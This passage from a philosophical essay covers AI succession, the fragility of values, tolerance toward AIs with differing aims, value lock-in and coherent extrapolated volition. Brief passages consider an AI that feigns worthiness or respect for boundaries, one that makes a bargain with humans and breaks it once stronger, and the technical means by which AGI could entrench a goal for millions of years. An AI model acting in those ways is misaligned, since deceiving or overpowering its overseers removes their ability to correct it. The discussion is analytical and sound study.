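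It is unclear how anyone could check whether an AI was worthy. Researchers can't yet tell whether a machine is conscious. An AI that wanted power would have good reason to appear worthy, and might have learned how by reading about Faggella's requirements.

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, set out his own conditions when he wrote about the quarrel between Page and Musk. He would want to know whether the machines were conscious, whether they were separate individuals, and whether they cared about things like art and philosophy. He would still have a reservation if they met every condition. He imagines an alien fleet coming to kill everybody and settle the earth, with a conscious and cultured crew that might use the planet as well as we do. He thinks people could reasonably fight back, which is close to what Bernard Williams said about his visitors from space.

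Jan Kulveit, a Czech AI researcher, asks why support for succession spreads, leaving aside whether its supporters are right. It is painful to believe that the technology you are building, or can't stop, may end humanity. An idea that presents this catastrophe as noble or inevitable relieves the pain, so people are inclined to adopt it and pass it on. He therefore expects such ideas to become more common as AI improves, whatever their merits.

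This is a reason to be suspicious of how comforting the idea is, particularly for people who build AI for a living, but it doesn't show that the idea is false. One could explain its opponents' view in a similar way, since fear of being replaced also spreads easily and evolution gave everybody a strong interest in their own descendants.

### Two buttons

The writer John David Pressman argues that if some AI successors would be worth having, people should accept a greater risk of AI taking over. He asks his readers to choose between two buttons.

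The *pause* button stops the development of advanced AI for thirty years. Pressman gives a 15 per cent chance that a nuclear war in that time would kill perhaps 95 per cent of people and leave the survivors in something like the Middle Ages. Without easily reached coal or oil, humanity would never recover. The *build* button carries a 10 per cent chance that AI kills everyone. This AI would be a thinking species with a temperament like ours, though, and it would go on to fill the universe with trillions of minds, in a future 70 per cent as valuable as the one we would have made.

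Let a future that avoids disaster score 1, and let permanent collapse score 0. Multiplying each outcome by its probability gives these results:

| Button | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 0.85 × 1 + 0.15 × 0 | 0.85 |
| Build, with a risk of a successor worth 0.7 | 0.90 × 1 + 0.10 × 0.7 | 0.97 |
| Build, with a risk of worthless squiggles | 0.90 × 1 + 0.10 × 0 | 0.90 |

Pressman thinks that anyone who judges actions by their results must press the build button. The table supports him, but the last row shows that this conclusion depends very little on the successor's value. Building beats pausing even when the AI makes nothing but squiggles, because building carries a 10 per cent chance of disaster and pausing carries a 15 per cent chance.

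This is awkward for Pressman, who sees a great moral difference between a successor and a squiggle maximiser and wouldn't accept the same gamble with squiggles. On these figures, pausing would match the gamble only if a squiggle universe scored −0.5, meaning the maximiser did additional harm worth half of everything humanity could hope to achieve. It might do some harm by destroying life elsewhere, but the invented figures used earlier put the harm of losing an alien civilisation at only 0.05. Pressman could instead say that life after a collapse would be worth more than a third of the best outcome, which would put pausing ahead. That is hard to believe of a small medieval population if the alternative is trillions of people among the stars. Otherwise he needs a premise from outside the calculation, such as that nobody should gamble with humanity's extinction for the sake of a better average.

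The successor's value matters more if the risk of takeover is higher. Building AI is the better bet up to a 15 per cent risk if the successor would produce only squiggles, and up to 50 per cent if the successor is worth 0.7. Someone who overestimates the successor's value could therefore accept a very high risk of takeover.

The calculation also assumes that building AI removes the danger of nuclear war. Advanced AI might help to keep the peace, but a race to build it might start a war. If a 15 per cent chance of collapse remained either way, building would score 0.85 × 0.97, or about 0.82, and pausing would score higher. Building would score higher only if AI brought the risk of collapse below about 12 per cent. Pausing only postpones the risk from AI, though people might use the thirty years to reduce it.

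Above all, the sum leaves out that the AI would be killing living people who never agreed to it. Scoring the successor's future at 0.7 weighs the good lives of trillions of new minds against the deaths of eight billion people, as if the new lives could make up for the deaths. The same reasoning would let a council demolish a block of flats with the tenants inside because it planned to build a better one for more people. Nuclear war would also kill people without their consent, and counting expected deaths alone favours the build button, since a 15 per cent chance of killing 95 per cent of people means more expected deaths than a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone. But those who press the build button would themselves be making the thing that kills, and exposing everyone else to it for the sake of a future that most of the victims never asked for. Pressman agrees that bringing about the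 takeover on purpose would be an atrocity, but he thinks it can be right to accept the risk of one.

His example also combines traits that are unlikely to occur together. Christiano reckons that a successor that owned whole galaxies could spare everybody while giving up very little. A species that killed eight billion people anyway would have little in common with the decent people it supposedly resembles, and there would be little reason to trust it to treat its own trillions well.

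## Would other people's values also count as squiggles?

Soares ranks humans with an aligned superintelligence first, as if humans were a single candidate. But a monk, a casino owner and a philosopher who cares only about pleasure would give a superintelligence very different instructions. In *An even deeper atheism* (2024), Carlsmith asks whether the reasoning that makes people fear a squiggle maximiser should also make them fear one another. He uses "atheism" to mean a lack of trust, first in nature and intelligence, and finally in everybody but oneself.

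### The argument in steps

Carlsmith doesn't number his premises, but the argument comes to this:

1. Some agent will become superintelligent, take control of the future and optimise it extremely hard for its own values.
2. When an agent optimises that hard, even a small error in its values can leave a future with almost nothing of worth.
3. People's values differ, and would still differ on reflection.
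4. The differences that remained would be of the kind that ruins a future.

It follows that if almost anyone else took control, the result would look to you much like squiggles.

Premise 2 is the claim that value is fragile. Values that agree in daily life can still lead to very different places. Scott Alexander, whom Carlsmith quotes, compares moral theories to train lines around San Francisco. Several lines share stations through the city, so it hardly matters which train you take there, but they end in towns on opposite sides of the map. Similarly, a utilitarian and a devout believer both give to charity and don't steal from the poor. But in Alexander's caricature, if each had unlimited power, the utilitarian would fill the universe with rats on heroin, and the believer would have everyone sing hymns in giant cubes of semiprecious stone.

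Carlsmith supports premise 3 with the example of his own friends, some of whom would be happy with the endlessly repeated experience or the pleasant illusion that Yudkowsky thinks would ruin the future. If they still felt that way on reflection, they would be squiggle maximisers by Yudkowsky's standard. Even people who agree on nearly everything can want opposite futures. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness as possible, while negative utilitarians only want to eliminate suffering and so would be satisfied with an empty universe.

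The argument depends on premise 4. Even if some small differences are fatal (premise 2) and people differ (premise 3), it doesn't follow that people differ in the fatal ways. Carlsmith credits the AI researcher Katja Grace with pointing out that Yudkowsky's examples are rather special kinds of small difference. Yudkowsky has also claimed more generally that if one began to alter an exact description of worthwhile happiness, the value of the resulting future would fall rapidly. If that were true of every alteration, premise 4 would follow from premise 3, but nobody has shown that it is.

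Without some limit on which differences matter, the argument applies to your future self as well as to other people. You might read a book or fall in love and want slightly different things next week, so you couldn't trust yourself with the future then either. Carlsmith means this to sound absurd. He doesn't attribute it to Yudkowsky, and he thinks a great many people would create a future far better than squiggles. He argues that those who expect disaster from an AI with slightly wrong values must explain why the same reasoning doesn't apply to human beings.

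A person's mind, like an AI's, can be described as a muddle of drives that could settle in any number of ways, so that description can't explain why only the AI's values would count as squiggles. Nor can the fact that the world corrects false beliefs but not bad goals. An engineer who is wrong about steel will see her bridge fall down, but nothing comparable happens to an AI that wants squiggles or to a man who wants statues of himself. People do start out much closer to one another than to an AI, with similar bodies, brains and upbringings, but it is an open question whether they start close enough to settle on similar values.

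### Hanson's complaint

Robin Hanson, an American economist who worked in AI research from 1984 to 1993, also compares AIs with other people, but to calm fears of AI. After recording a series of conversations about AI risk, he concluded in *AI Risk Convo Synthesis* that the best single explanation of the disagreement was that some people "other" the AIs more, seeing them as a hostile outside group, much as some people see foreigners. He expects human values to change enormously even without AI, and each generation to take wealth and power from the one before. Yet the people most worried about AI want to restrict it far more tightly than they would any person or company.

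Hanson would rather see AIs as descendants. In *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023), he expects them to inherit laughter, friendship, law and much else from us. He thinks holding back AI is as mistaken as forbidding anyone to leave the earth because people in space would eventually outnumber those at home and might attack them. In a 2012 comment on a paper about superintelligence, he also worried about "value totalitarianism", the global control needed to stop any team from creating descendants without officially approved values. He admitted that it belonged among the options.

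His case for AIs as descendants relies on evolution, which selects for creatures that favour their offspring, however strange the offspring are. That explains some of our instincts but doesn't give anyone a reason to follow them. A man has no duty to donate to every sperm bank in the country, even though evolution would favour him if he did.

In *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?* (2024), Carlsmith replies to Hanson that fear of AI is mere prejudice only if AIs are no more likely than future humans to kill people or make the future worthless. Hanson thinks they will be no more likely to, because developers will build AIs to fit into human jobs and laws will restrain them as they restrain us. Carlsmith finds neither reason sufficient. A spy working as a butler can do the job very well without sharing the family's interests, and laws may not restrain AIs that hold most of the power.

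He takes the other half of the complaint more seriously. If Hanson is right about how far human values will drift, our distant descendants might build a world that we would find worthless even if we understood it completely. Anyone who cares about the future would then have a reason to control those descendants, and most people feel uneasy about that.

Nearly everyone is glad of whatever gave them their values, so our being glad that the ancient Greeks didn't fix ours in place is a weak argument for letting values change. A population that loved suffering would also be glad that nobody had interfered with its ancestors. Carlsmith suggests asking whether the *Greeks* would be glad, on reflection. If someone could have convinced Aristotle that slavery was wrong, then preventing its abolition would have been a mistake by his own standards. Hanson can't easily use this answer, because he thinks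 reason has had only a modest influence on how values change. So he seems to be asking people to accept a future that they would hate even after careful thought, and he gives them little reason to.

### Would people agree if they thought for longer?

One way to reject premise 3 is to predict that people would end up with the same values. *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence* reports such an argument from the philosopher Michael Smith, who says that moral debate has tended to end in agreement and takes this as evidence that it will continue to.

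Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Moorhouse and MacAskill's sequel to *No Easy Eutopia*, gives several reasons to doubt this. People agree about health and wealth partly because these are useful for almost any purpose, and the agreement could end once everyone has plenty of both. Some agreement also comes from pressure. The Mormon Church endorsed polygamy until 1890, when its president announced a revelation against it after years of pressure from the US government. Most Mormons now disapprove of the practice.

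People have also done very little moral reflection so far. Their values could move much further apart as they do more, just as two walkers who leave the same spot can end up further apart the longer they walk. If there is no moral truth for people to converge on, it is hard to see why they would end up with the same values. Even two classical utilitarians would have to agree on which experiences are best, including ones that nobody has yet had, and on what kind of brain or machine produces them most efficiently.

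If there is a moral truth, people might find it and still not act on it. For example, a man may suspect that endless reflection would lead him to give his wife's interests no more weight than a stranger's, but he will probably still buy her a birthday present.

The image of walkers is slightly misleading, because people can talk to each other as they reflect, and they share hunger, grief and love for their children. This makes broad agreement plausible, but it doesn't make exact agreement likely, and Carlsmith is right that those who rely on exact agreement have yet to defend it.

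### How much would be lost?

People might not need to agree exactly, because many of the things they want take few resources. A woman who wants a long life, a garden and her grandchildren nearby needs far less than a galaxy, so it hardly matters to her what other people do with the remaining resources.

But some wants have no such limit. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine people who collect galaxies for their own sake, or who need a larger monument than a rival's. The very rich also don't reliably spend what is left over on others. Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that billionaires give away about 6 per cent of what their wealth would earn at a 5 per cent return. Carlsmith adds that if limited wants would make it safe to share a universe with other people, developers might try to build AIs with limited wants too. That is worth trying, but an AI that wanted only a thousand squiggles might still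 use up a planet to guard and recount them.

Values may also be less fragile than premise 4 requires. A universe run entirely to a devout Mormon's taste, rather than filled with squiggles, would lack coffee but be full of families, music and worship. An atheist might think that much of it rested on a mistake, but would hardly say that bare rock would be just as good. Most human ideals include conscious beings who enjoy their lives and love one another. If those are the goods that multiply the value of all the others, a universe built on one of these ideals would lose only goods that add to the total.

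So premise 4 seems false for most pairs of people and true for some. A negative utilitarian's empty universe would be no better than squiggles, and a sadist's universe would be worse. The Mormon universe might be far worse than the best possible one, but it would be much better than squiggles. The same reasoning gives some hope about AI, because a system that had learned most of what people care about, and cared about it too, might also get the important parts right.

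### The neighbours who love paperclips

Premise 1 assumes that one agent takes everything, and Carlsmith thinks much of the trouble comes from that assumption. People have never all wanted the same things. They get along partly because laws, elections and the strength of others keep anyone from having unlimited power. One reader of his essay points out that if every newcomer with different values made us worse off, population growth would have been a disaster. Yet few people would prefer a world of 800 million to one of 8 billion, even though each of them would have a larger share of the power.

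In *Being nicer than Clippy* (2024), Carlsmith describes how people with different aims could live together. "Clippy" is a nickname for the paperclip maximiser. He imagines a sect whose members are honest, kind and law-abiding, but mainly want to spend their money on making paperclips, which they stack in boxes in their gardens and garages. Most people in a liberal society would think this eccentric but leave them alone, as they do stamp collectors.

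The example separates two fears about AI that people tend to lump together. One is that it will kill people, steal from them or overthrow their government. The other is that it will use the future's resources for something worthless. The sect only uses resources that way. Carlsmith calls a wish to control what others do with what is properly theirs a *meddling* preference, and thinks that tolerant people shouldn't enforce such wishes. This doesn't permit cruelty in private. Parents may not torture their children at home, and he would say the same of anyone who ran suffering digital minds on a home computer.

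On this view, the main difference between us and Clippy, the hypothetical paperclip maximiser, is how we treat those who want other things. If Clippy had better taste in objects, it would still take people apart to make those objects. A strict classical utilitarian with enough power would also take people apart, since human bodies are an inefficient use of atoms if all you want is pleasure. A nice person treats the fact that others don't want to die as a reason not to kill them, whatever their tastes.

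In a harder version of Carlsmith's case, the sect's members work hard, cooperate well and come to own most of the economy without breaking any rules. Everyone else keeps a large and secure garden, but most of the galaxies will become paperclips. He thinks this would be a catastrophic waste, but he compares it to losing a race to settle empty land, not to being invaded. Self-defence can justify killing an invader, but it doesn't justify killing a neighbour who is getting rich by selling good products.

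Carlsmith would also give AIs that are moral patients a say in the future if we already share the world with them. In the comments on *Being nicer than Clippy*, Wei Dai, a writer on AI and philosophy, objects that people should keep their resources until they know what is right, because they can hand them over later. Carlsmith answers that a small team of programmers could use the same argument to keep power from the rest of humanity. Dai replies that refusing to take power from people who have it is different from giving AIs power they don't have. Dai's reply seems good for AIs that nobody has built yet, but weaker for AIs that already live and work among us.

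Other commenters ask whether respect for boundaries would last. The AI researcher Steven Byrnes points out that a person who wants allies has to treat them well, while an AI could make copies of itself instead. An AI that only pretended to respect boundaries could also gain an advantage over one that really did. And if every mind had a right to its own space, someone could claim most of the universe by producing billions of very simple minds.

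Carlsmith accepts that tolerance isn't enough. A society could respect everyone's property and still end up without love, joy or even consciousness, if nobody with power cared about them.

### Share or fight?

Tolerance can also be in each side's interest. Suppose two parties want different futures and are equally likely to win a fight for all the resources. If they fight, each has a 50% chance of getting everything, which it values at 1, and a 50% chance of getting nothing. Whether they should divide the resources instead depends on how much each values a share *s*.

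| Value of a share *s* | Fighting | An even split |
|---|---|---|
| √*s* (each extra galaxy matters less) | 0.5 | √0.5 ≈ 0.71 |
| *s* (each matters equally) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| *s*² (each matters more) | 0.5 | 0.25 |

In the first row, both parties gain about 40 per cent by sharing. In the second, neither gains anything. But if a fight destroyed a tenth of the resources, it would be worth only 0.45 to each, so they would do better to share. Parties like those in the third row would rather gamble.

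Even parties in the second row can gain from a bargain if they care most about different things. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Gains from Trade through Compromise* describes one group that wants to end the suffering of wild animals and another that wants to preserve nature. They agree to remove 60 per cent of the suffering animals, starting with those the second group would miss least, such as some insects, while keeping some of every kind. Each side might then get 60 per cent of what it wants for certain, instead of an even chance of getting all or none of it.

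Similarly, Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that people with ordinary tastes could have the Milky Way and total utilitarians could have every other reachable galaxy, which would give both groups nearly everything they wanted.

A squiggle maximiser could make such a bargain too. It belongs in the second row, because it values every squiggle equally. If it has a 90 per cent chance of beating humanity, it should accept any share above 90 per cent. For people whose values follow the square-root rule, fighting has an expected value of 0.1, so they should accept any share above 1 per cent. If people receive 5 per cent, the maximiser gets 0.95 instead of 0.9, and people get 0.22 instead of 0.1.

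However, Yudkowsky expects that people would have no chance of winning, in which case the maximiser would have no reason to offer them anything. It might also agree to share, then take the rest once it was stronger. One proposal for bargains between AIs is that the two sides build a third AI together to enforce the deal, then hand it their resources a little at a time. People could use this method only if they could check what the third AI would do.

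### The patchwork quilt

In *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt* (2025), Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues argue that AI researchers should stop counting on agreement. Most of them work at Google DeepMind, but the views are their own. The title comes from the American philosopher Richard Rorty, who compared moral progress to sewing a huge quilt of many colours rather than to getting a clearer view of something "true and deep".

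Leibo and colleagues reject what they call the Axiom of Rational Convergence, the assumption that rational people with enough time and information would agree on ethics. They compare it to Euclid's axiom about parallel lines, which mathematicians can replace and still have a consistent geometry. They see little sign that education or longer discussion makes differences in belief disappear. For example, Christians believe in a soul and Buddhists deny that there is one, and some societies think it fair to divide things equally while others think it fair to reward effort.

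In their view, courts, parliaments and habits of compromise hold a society together. Members of opposing parties can pass a law without wanting the same things, as long as they follow the chamber's rules. So they think researchers should ask "How can we live together?" instead of how to align AI with human values. An AI that writes comedy could tell a joke that would be out of place coming from an office IT assistant. Communities would adapt their own systems within wider limits, and many overlapping authorities would share control.

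This approach doesn't depend on premise 3 being false, which is a great advantage over waiting for everyone to agree. Leibo and colleagues deny that it permits everything, since people can study and improve the "stitches" that hold communities together, whatever each community values. But those stitches are values too. Someone who would rather rule than compromise won't be persuaded by the fact that compromise keeps the peace, so others need enough power to restrain him.

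Leibo and colleagues therefore regard the concentration of power as the main danger, whether humans or AIs hold it. They want institutions that grow stronger when someone tries to manipulate them, but they don't explain how to build institutions that could withstand a superintelligence.

The quilt also favours those who can press their own claims. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that many groups of people won better treatment by protesting, striking and persuading others, but chickens can do none of these things. A society could settle every dispute between its human communities peacefully and still treat its chickens as farms do now.

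## Should human values be locked in?

Leibo and colleagues expect people to keep revising their norms and values for as long as there are people. AI could make that impossible by fixing them in place. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), William MacAskill calls this *value lock-in*, which he defines as an event after which one set of values, or a fixed mixture of several, persists for an extremely long time.

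MacAskill compares society today to molten glass, which a glassblower can still bend. Once the glass cools, it keeps its shape, whether beautiful or deformed. Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022) identifies the contentious claims behind this comparison, which are that society is fairly plastic now, that people can shape its future values, and that history moves from "early plasticity" to "later rigidity".

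Most of what people do has no lasting effect on the distant future. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, a later essay by MacAskill, therefore looks for events whose effects depend on the path history takes and last about as long as those of extinction. Such an event can happen without anyone intending it as a decision about ethics. For example, which country dominates this century might have effects that last that long.

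### How a goal could outlast its makers

Rulers have often wanted their values to outlast them, but most have failed because their successors misunderstood or ignored their wishes, their institutions decayed, or rivals conquered their states. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any mental work a human can, could remove all three obstacles.

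The AI would begin by keeping an exact record of the goal. A computer can store many copies, compare them and repair any that differ from the majority. Say the goal takes a million characters to write down, and each character in each copy has a 1 in 1,000 chance of going wrong in a given year. With 21 copies and a yearly repair, the computer loses a character only if at least 11 copies go wrong at the same spot in the same year. The chance of losing even one character in a trillion years is then about 1 in 3 billion. This assumes that the faults are independent, which would not be true if a hacker could reach all 21 copies at once.

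Even if an institution preserves the exact text of its constitution, judges can disagree about what it means, and new judges bring new interpretations. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that the institution could also store an AI that understood what the founders wanted, and start up a fresh copy whenever a doubtful case arose.

It would also need staff who don't change. A dictator's guards might turn on him, and they eventually retire or die. If AI systems did the work of soldiers, police and officials, each could be a copy of a system whose loyalty the founders had already tested. When a machine wore out, its software would run on a new one.

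Finally, the institution would have to stop anyone else from overthrowing it. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think that if most of the world's economic and military powers set it up and gave it the means to defend itself, it could pursue its goal for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

They claim only that this would be technically feasible, not that it is likely or that it would be good. It also requires an AI whose goals somebody can set reliably, which nobody yet knows how to build.

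Robin Hanson is sceptical about lock-in. His review of MacAskill's book, *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (Overcoming Bias), points out that firms, cities and nations can last indefinitely, yet their values often change a great deal. But the people who run them keep changing, and AI staff need not. His better example is software, which doesn't age but "rots" because everything around it changes. A goal could rot in the same way. "Protect every citizen" has no settled meaning once a citizen can make a thousand copies of herself, and an AI preserved to interpret it would have to rule on cases its makers never imagined. An exact copy of one of today's language models would also preserve its inconsistencies, such as changes in the relative value it places on different lives when it writes a school essay instead of a news article.

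Hanson adds that lasting values aren't enough for lock-in without a takeover, and he doubts that any one AI or organisation could get far enough ahead of the rest to take over. He thinks even a power that ruled the earth would face competition from aliens in roughly a billion years. That is a fair objection to the claim that lock-in could last forever, but a billion years of bad government would still be a serious harm.

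### Old mistakes or no control

People in many societies took slavery for granted for thousands of years. If an ancient empire had locked in its values, there would still be slave markets. MacAskill argues that even without lock-in, slavery might have survived if a small number of early campaigners hadn't turned opinion against it.

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Yudkowsky asks whether we too will look like barbarians within a few years. He suggests that keeping chimpanzees in cages or sending children to school may be the next practice to horrify everyone. He also imagines showing the America of 2000 to Americans of 1800. Abolitionists might be glad that slavery had ended, but he thinks most of them would recoil from marriages between black and white people. So it would have been dangerous to let even the people who were right about slavery lock in their values permanently.

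This is a strong argument against freezing what people now believe, but values can also get worse. Germany and the Soviet Union put millions of people into forced labour in the twentieth century, long after most of Europe had turned against slavery. Someone who remembers that may want to lock in at least the ban on slavery.

If people lock nothing in, something other than good judgement may determine which values survive. MacAskill expects the winners to be ideologies that produce the greatest military power and suppress the others. Faster population growth would also help a culture spread, whether or not life in it was better. He calls this problem the *lock-in paradox*: people need to lock in some institutions and ideas to prevent a more thorough lock-in.

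In *The Abolition of Man* (1943), the literary scholar and Christian writer C. S. Lewis warned of a different danger. He argued that what we call humanity's power over nature is often the power of some people over others. If one generation learned to make its descendants whatever it pleased, through eugenics and scientific education, all later generations would be weaker than it was. Even if they had wonderful machines, their ancestors would already have decided how they would use them. Within the dominant generation, too, only a few planners would hold the power. If those planners had abandoned all inherited morality, they would have only their own impulses to guide them.

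Parents shape their children too, but children can rebel, and so can their own children. Lewis's warning applies when nobody can later undo the shaping, whether the planners are kind or cruel. He objected to planners designing later generations, but he wasn't defending an open-ended search for new values. He believed that many civilisations share a permanent core of morality, which people could develop from within but never replace.

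### Four things one could make permanent

Proposals for escaping this dilemma differ in how much they would lock in. One way to compare them is to imagine each being adopted in 1700, when slavery was legal in much of the world.

| What to lock in | What stays open | Effect on slavery, if adopted in 1700 |
|---|---|---|
| Present values | How to apply them | It would probably have continued |
| Values on reflection | Whatever wiser people would want left open | It would probably have ended, if enslaved people's wishes counted |
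| A fixed floor | Everything above the floor | It would have ended only if the floor ruled it out |
| The conditions for moral inquiry | All conclusions | It might have ended, after a wait of unknown length |

One advantage of locking in present values is that we can find out what they are by asking people, though the answers aren't always encouraging. In *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, Kazeev and Phan (2026) cite UNICEF estimates that about 80 per cent of the world's children aged 2 to 14 suffer violent discipline in a given month, and that about 30 per cent of adults think physical punishment is necessary to raise a child properly. People who disagree about physical punishment can't all have their present values locked in.

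Somebody could choose a short list of better principles instead. Yudkowsky complains that people who propose such lists never include an emergency exit in case they are wrong. The fragility of value is another problem, since an AI that served only the listed values might keep everybody safe by taking away their liberty.

### What people would want if they were wiser

Yudkowsky's own proposal begins with an example in which Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. If Fred knew that, he would want box B, and Yudkowsky calls this wish Fred's *volition*.

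Harder cases involve Fred's character as well as his knowledge. Fred decides to kill Steve and says he must stop Steve from hurting people. In fact Fred hates Steve, although he believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to become someone who hates nobody. If the person Fred hopes to become would be horrified by the murder, Yudkowsky doesn't count the murder as part of Fred's volition.

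*Coherent extrapolated volition* applies this to everyone. It is what humanity would wish "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together. The AI works out how people's wishes would develop ("extrapolated") and acts where those wishes agree ("coherent"). Strength of feeling matters as well as numbers, so a clear, strong preference held by 10 per cent of people might outweigh a confused, feeble one held by 60 per cent.

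Yudkowsky also suggests that forbidding something should take less agreement than doing it. If our distant future selves will probably treasure cheesecake for reasons we can't understand, that is a poor reason to fill everyone's life with cheesecake now, but a good reason not to destroy the cheesecakes we have. By the end of the paper he was no longer sure that such rules belonged in the AI's starting instructions, because a rule requiring compromise is very hard to remove by compromise.

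Yudkowsky doesn't intend even the procedure to be permanent. The AI would first work out what wiser people would want instead of that procedure, and if they wanted no such AI, it would shut itself down in an orderly way. But its makers would still choose whose wishes it consults at the start and what counts as becoming wiser. He would start with living humans and let them decide whether to include chimpanzees. Moret objected to this on behalf of animals.

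The outcome of reflection may also depend on the order in which people learn things. Suppose a woman from a bullfighting town has never thought much about animals. If she first spends a month with a vet who treats wounded bulls, she might decide that the fights are cruel, and later read the town's history as a record of how people get used to cruelty. If she studies the history first, she might come to see the fights as what holds the town together, and conclude after her month with the vet that the bulls need better care. She ends up knowing the same facts either way. If both orders are fair ways to reflect, there is no single answer to the question of what she would want on reflection.

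Yudkowsky concedes something close to this when he says that different reasonable definitions of volition may settle at different end points. He accepts this if each is a nice place to live. That is sensible if the end points are all good, but less comforting if one of them includes permanent bullfighting. Whoever chose the order would also have the kind of power that worried Lewis. The AI could avoid choosing by leaving open any question whose answer depends on the order, and Yudkowsky does want it to leave options open where people's future wishes are unpredictable. But if most moral questions depended on the order, the AI could act on little beyond wishes such as not being turned into paperclips.

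A trusted person could inspect the result and stop the AI if it looked terrible. Yudkowsky considers appointing such a "Last Judge", but asks whether the past should have a veto over the future. He thinks even a very good future is certain to contain something that would horrify us, as the year 2000 would have horrified a judge from 1800. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* recommends the whole scheme only to builders who are extremely confident that they can align an AI with complicated goals.

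### A floor with the rest left open

A more modest plan is to fix a few minimum standards and let people differ about everything else. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that locking in present values would produce a future worth 0.6. Leaving everything open has an even chance of moral progress, worth 0.9, or decline, worth 0.2, for an average of 0.55. Minimum standards that prevented the worst of the decline might raise the bad outcome to 0.5 and the average to 0.7, better than either alternative. But if the standards contained a mistake that also held the good outcome down to 0.6, the average would fall back to 0.55. The standards should therefore be few, and the people who set them need to get them right.

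Kazeev and Phan's floor has four parts: competence, factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. The AI should aim for competence, which means solving the user's problem, but it may not violate the other three to get a better result. For example, it may help write a persuasive sales pitch but may not invent a customer's testimonial. It also may not exaggerate a drug's benefits, even if the patient would then take the pills more regularly and recover. If it can't help without crossing one of these limits, it can refuse.

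Above the floor, the AI would adapt to its users. It would consider a culture's reliance on family in old age, and present the range of reasonable views on growth and conservation. Kazeev and Phan call the floor non-negotiable, but they want its custodians to publish each version with reasons and let communities, researchers and regulators challenge it. Society could therefore revise the floor, though users couldn't override it in a conversation, which makes the proposal much less rigid than lock-in, and safer.

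They admit that the floor comes from a particular tradition, but argue that each part is judged by something other than popular opinion: accuracy by the facts, competence by results, honesty by what the system itself represents as true, and lawfulness by whether the authorities apply rules predictably. They also think pursuing almost any set of goals requires these things. They contrast this with extrapolated volition, under which an AI would deceive people if it concluded that a wiser humanity would approve.

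The slavery test shows a drawback of this defence, which is that standards useful for almost any goal are useful for bad goals too. If a planter in 1700 asked for help with his accounts, an AI could give him accurate figures, deceive nobody and obey the law of the colony, and the plantation would run more smoothly. Accuracy would do some good, because the AI couldn't repeat falsehoods about the abilities of enslaved people. Kazeev and Phan also say that lawfulness doesn't oblige an AI to carry out every lawful request, and that it concerns predictable rules rather than the justice of each statute. But none of the four parts forbids owning a person. Adding that rule would make the floor much better, but it would also add a moral claim that no benchmark can check.

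### Keeping the argument going

MacAskill would lock in even less. Crooked Timber's *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (2023) quotes his view that if lock-in is coming anyway, people should push for values that are "open-minded, ecumenical, and morally exploratory", but that removing the risk of lock-in would be better. His ideal is a *long reflection*, a stable period in which humanity is safe from catastrophe and can work out what a good future would be. He thinks this would be worth many centuries before settling other star systems or locking in any values.

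Besides patience, people would need enough free speech for better ideas to spread, and enough different cultures and political systems to learn from. MacAskill even considers international rules to stop any one country from becoming too populous, as competition law stops one firm from dominating a market.

Hanson objects that someone would have to enforce those rules. A central power strong enough to hold back rival cultures for centuries could itself impose the permanent values that the plan is meant to prevent. Dividing enforcement among several powers would reduce this danger, but they would then have to keep one another from cheating. Hanson's doubts about the influence of reason are a weaker objection, because MacAskill can share them and still want to give reasoned argument more room.

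Waiting also harms those who are mistreated in the meantime. Under this plan, an enslaved person in 1700 would have had to hope that the debate finished within her lifetime, and a hen in a crowded shed can't take part in the debate. People can avoid some of this harm by acting on their best present judgement in ways that others could later reverse. For example, a parliament can free slaves or close a farm this year without settling ethics for the next million years.

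### Is AI already narrowing opinion?

A long reflection needs people who disagree. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) investigates whether chatbots could reduce that disagreement without anyone planning it. Developers train a model on what people say, users read it in the model's answers, and developers train the next model on what those users say. If a woman tells a chatbot that a river is three metres deep, and a later version gives her the same figure, she may take this as independent confirmation when the figure came from her.

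Qiu and colleagues put this into a mathematical model in which many people and one AI try to estimate a quantity. Everyone takes measurements and also listens to the AI, which learns from everyone. With N − 1 people, the group gets stuck on a wrong answer when

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

where λ₁ is how much the AI trusts each person and λ₂ is how much each person trusts the AI. A value of 1 means trusting the other's belief as much as one's own. With 100 people, both values only have to exceed 0.1. The reason is that each round counts the same evidence again, so confidence grows faster than new measurements can correct it. The theorem doesn't say how wrong the answer will be, and a group that got stuck after many good measurements might be very close to the truth. It also concerns questions with a correct answer, which some philosophers think moral questions lack.

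Next they used a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, to simulate 100 people with opinions taken from an internet debating forum, and an authority that summarised those opinions and reported back. On all four topics the group ended up near one extreme, at about 0.1 or 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. But 100 copies of one model are likely to be swayed by the same arguments, and real people also talk to one another, read newspapers and resist changing their minds.

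The evidence from real users comes from WildChat, a record of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with OpenAI's models through a third-party website over a year. Qiu and colleagues extracted the ideas in the users' messages, picked out the 2.5 per cent most concerned with morality, politics or religion, and measured how varied they were. Over the year, this variety fell among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of the cheaper GPT-3.5-turbo.

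They also checked whether the trend in variety changed suddenly when the website switched to a newer version of a model. On their main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three switches they could test, though at one switch the result depended on the measure used. They then followed the most active 1 per cent of users across the switches. All six measures of variety fell, but only two of the falls were statistically significant, and the fall in the main measure narrowly missed significance.

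Qiu and colleagues call this early evidence and say they aren't certain why the drops occurred. New versions of a chatbot may attract different uses, and what people ask a chatbot about isn't the same as what they believe. The models in the study are also old now. Less variety in a year of messages is also much less extreme than one set of values ruling the galaxy. A better test would give randomly chosen users different versions of a chatbot and follow their opinions for years. The companies that run the chatbots are best placed to do this.

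## What should be protected from optimisation, and how?

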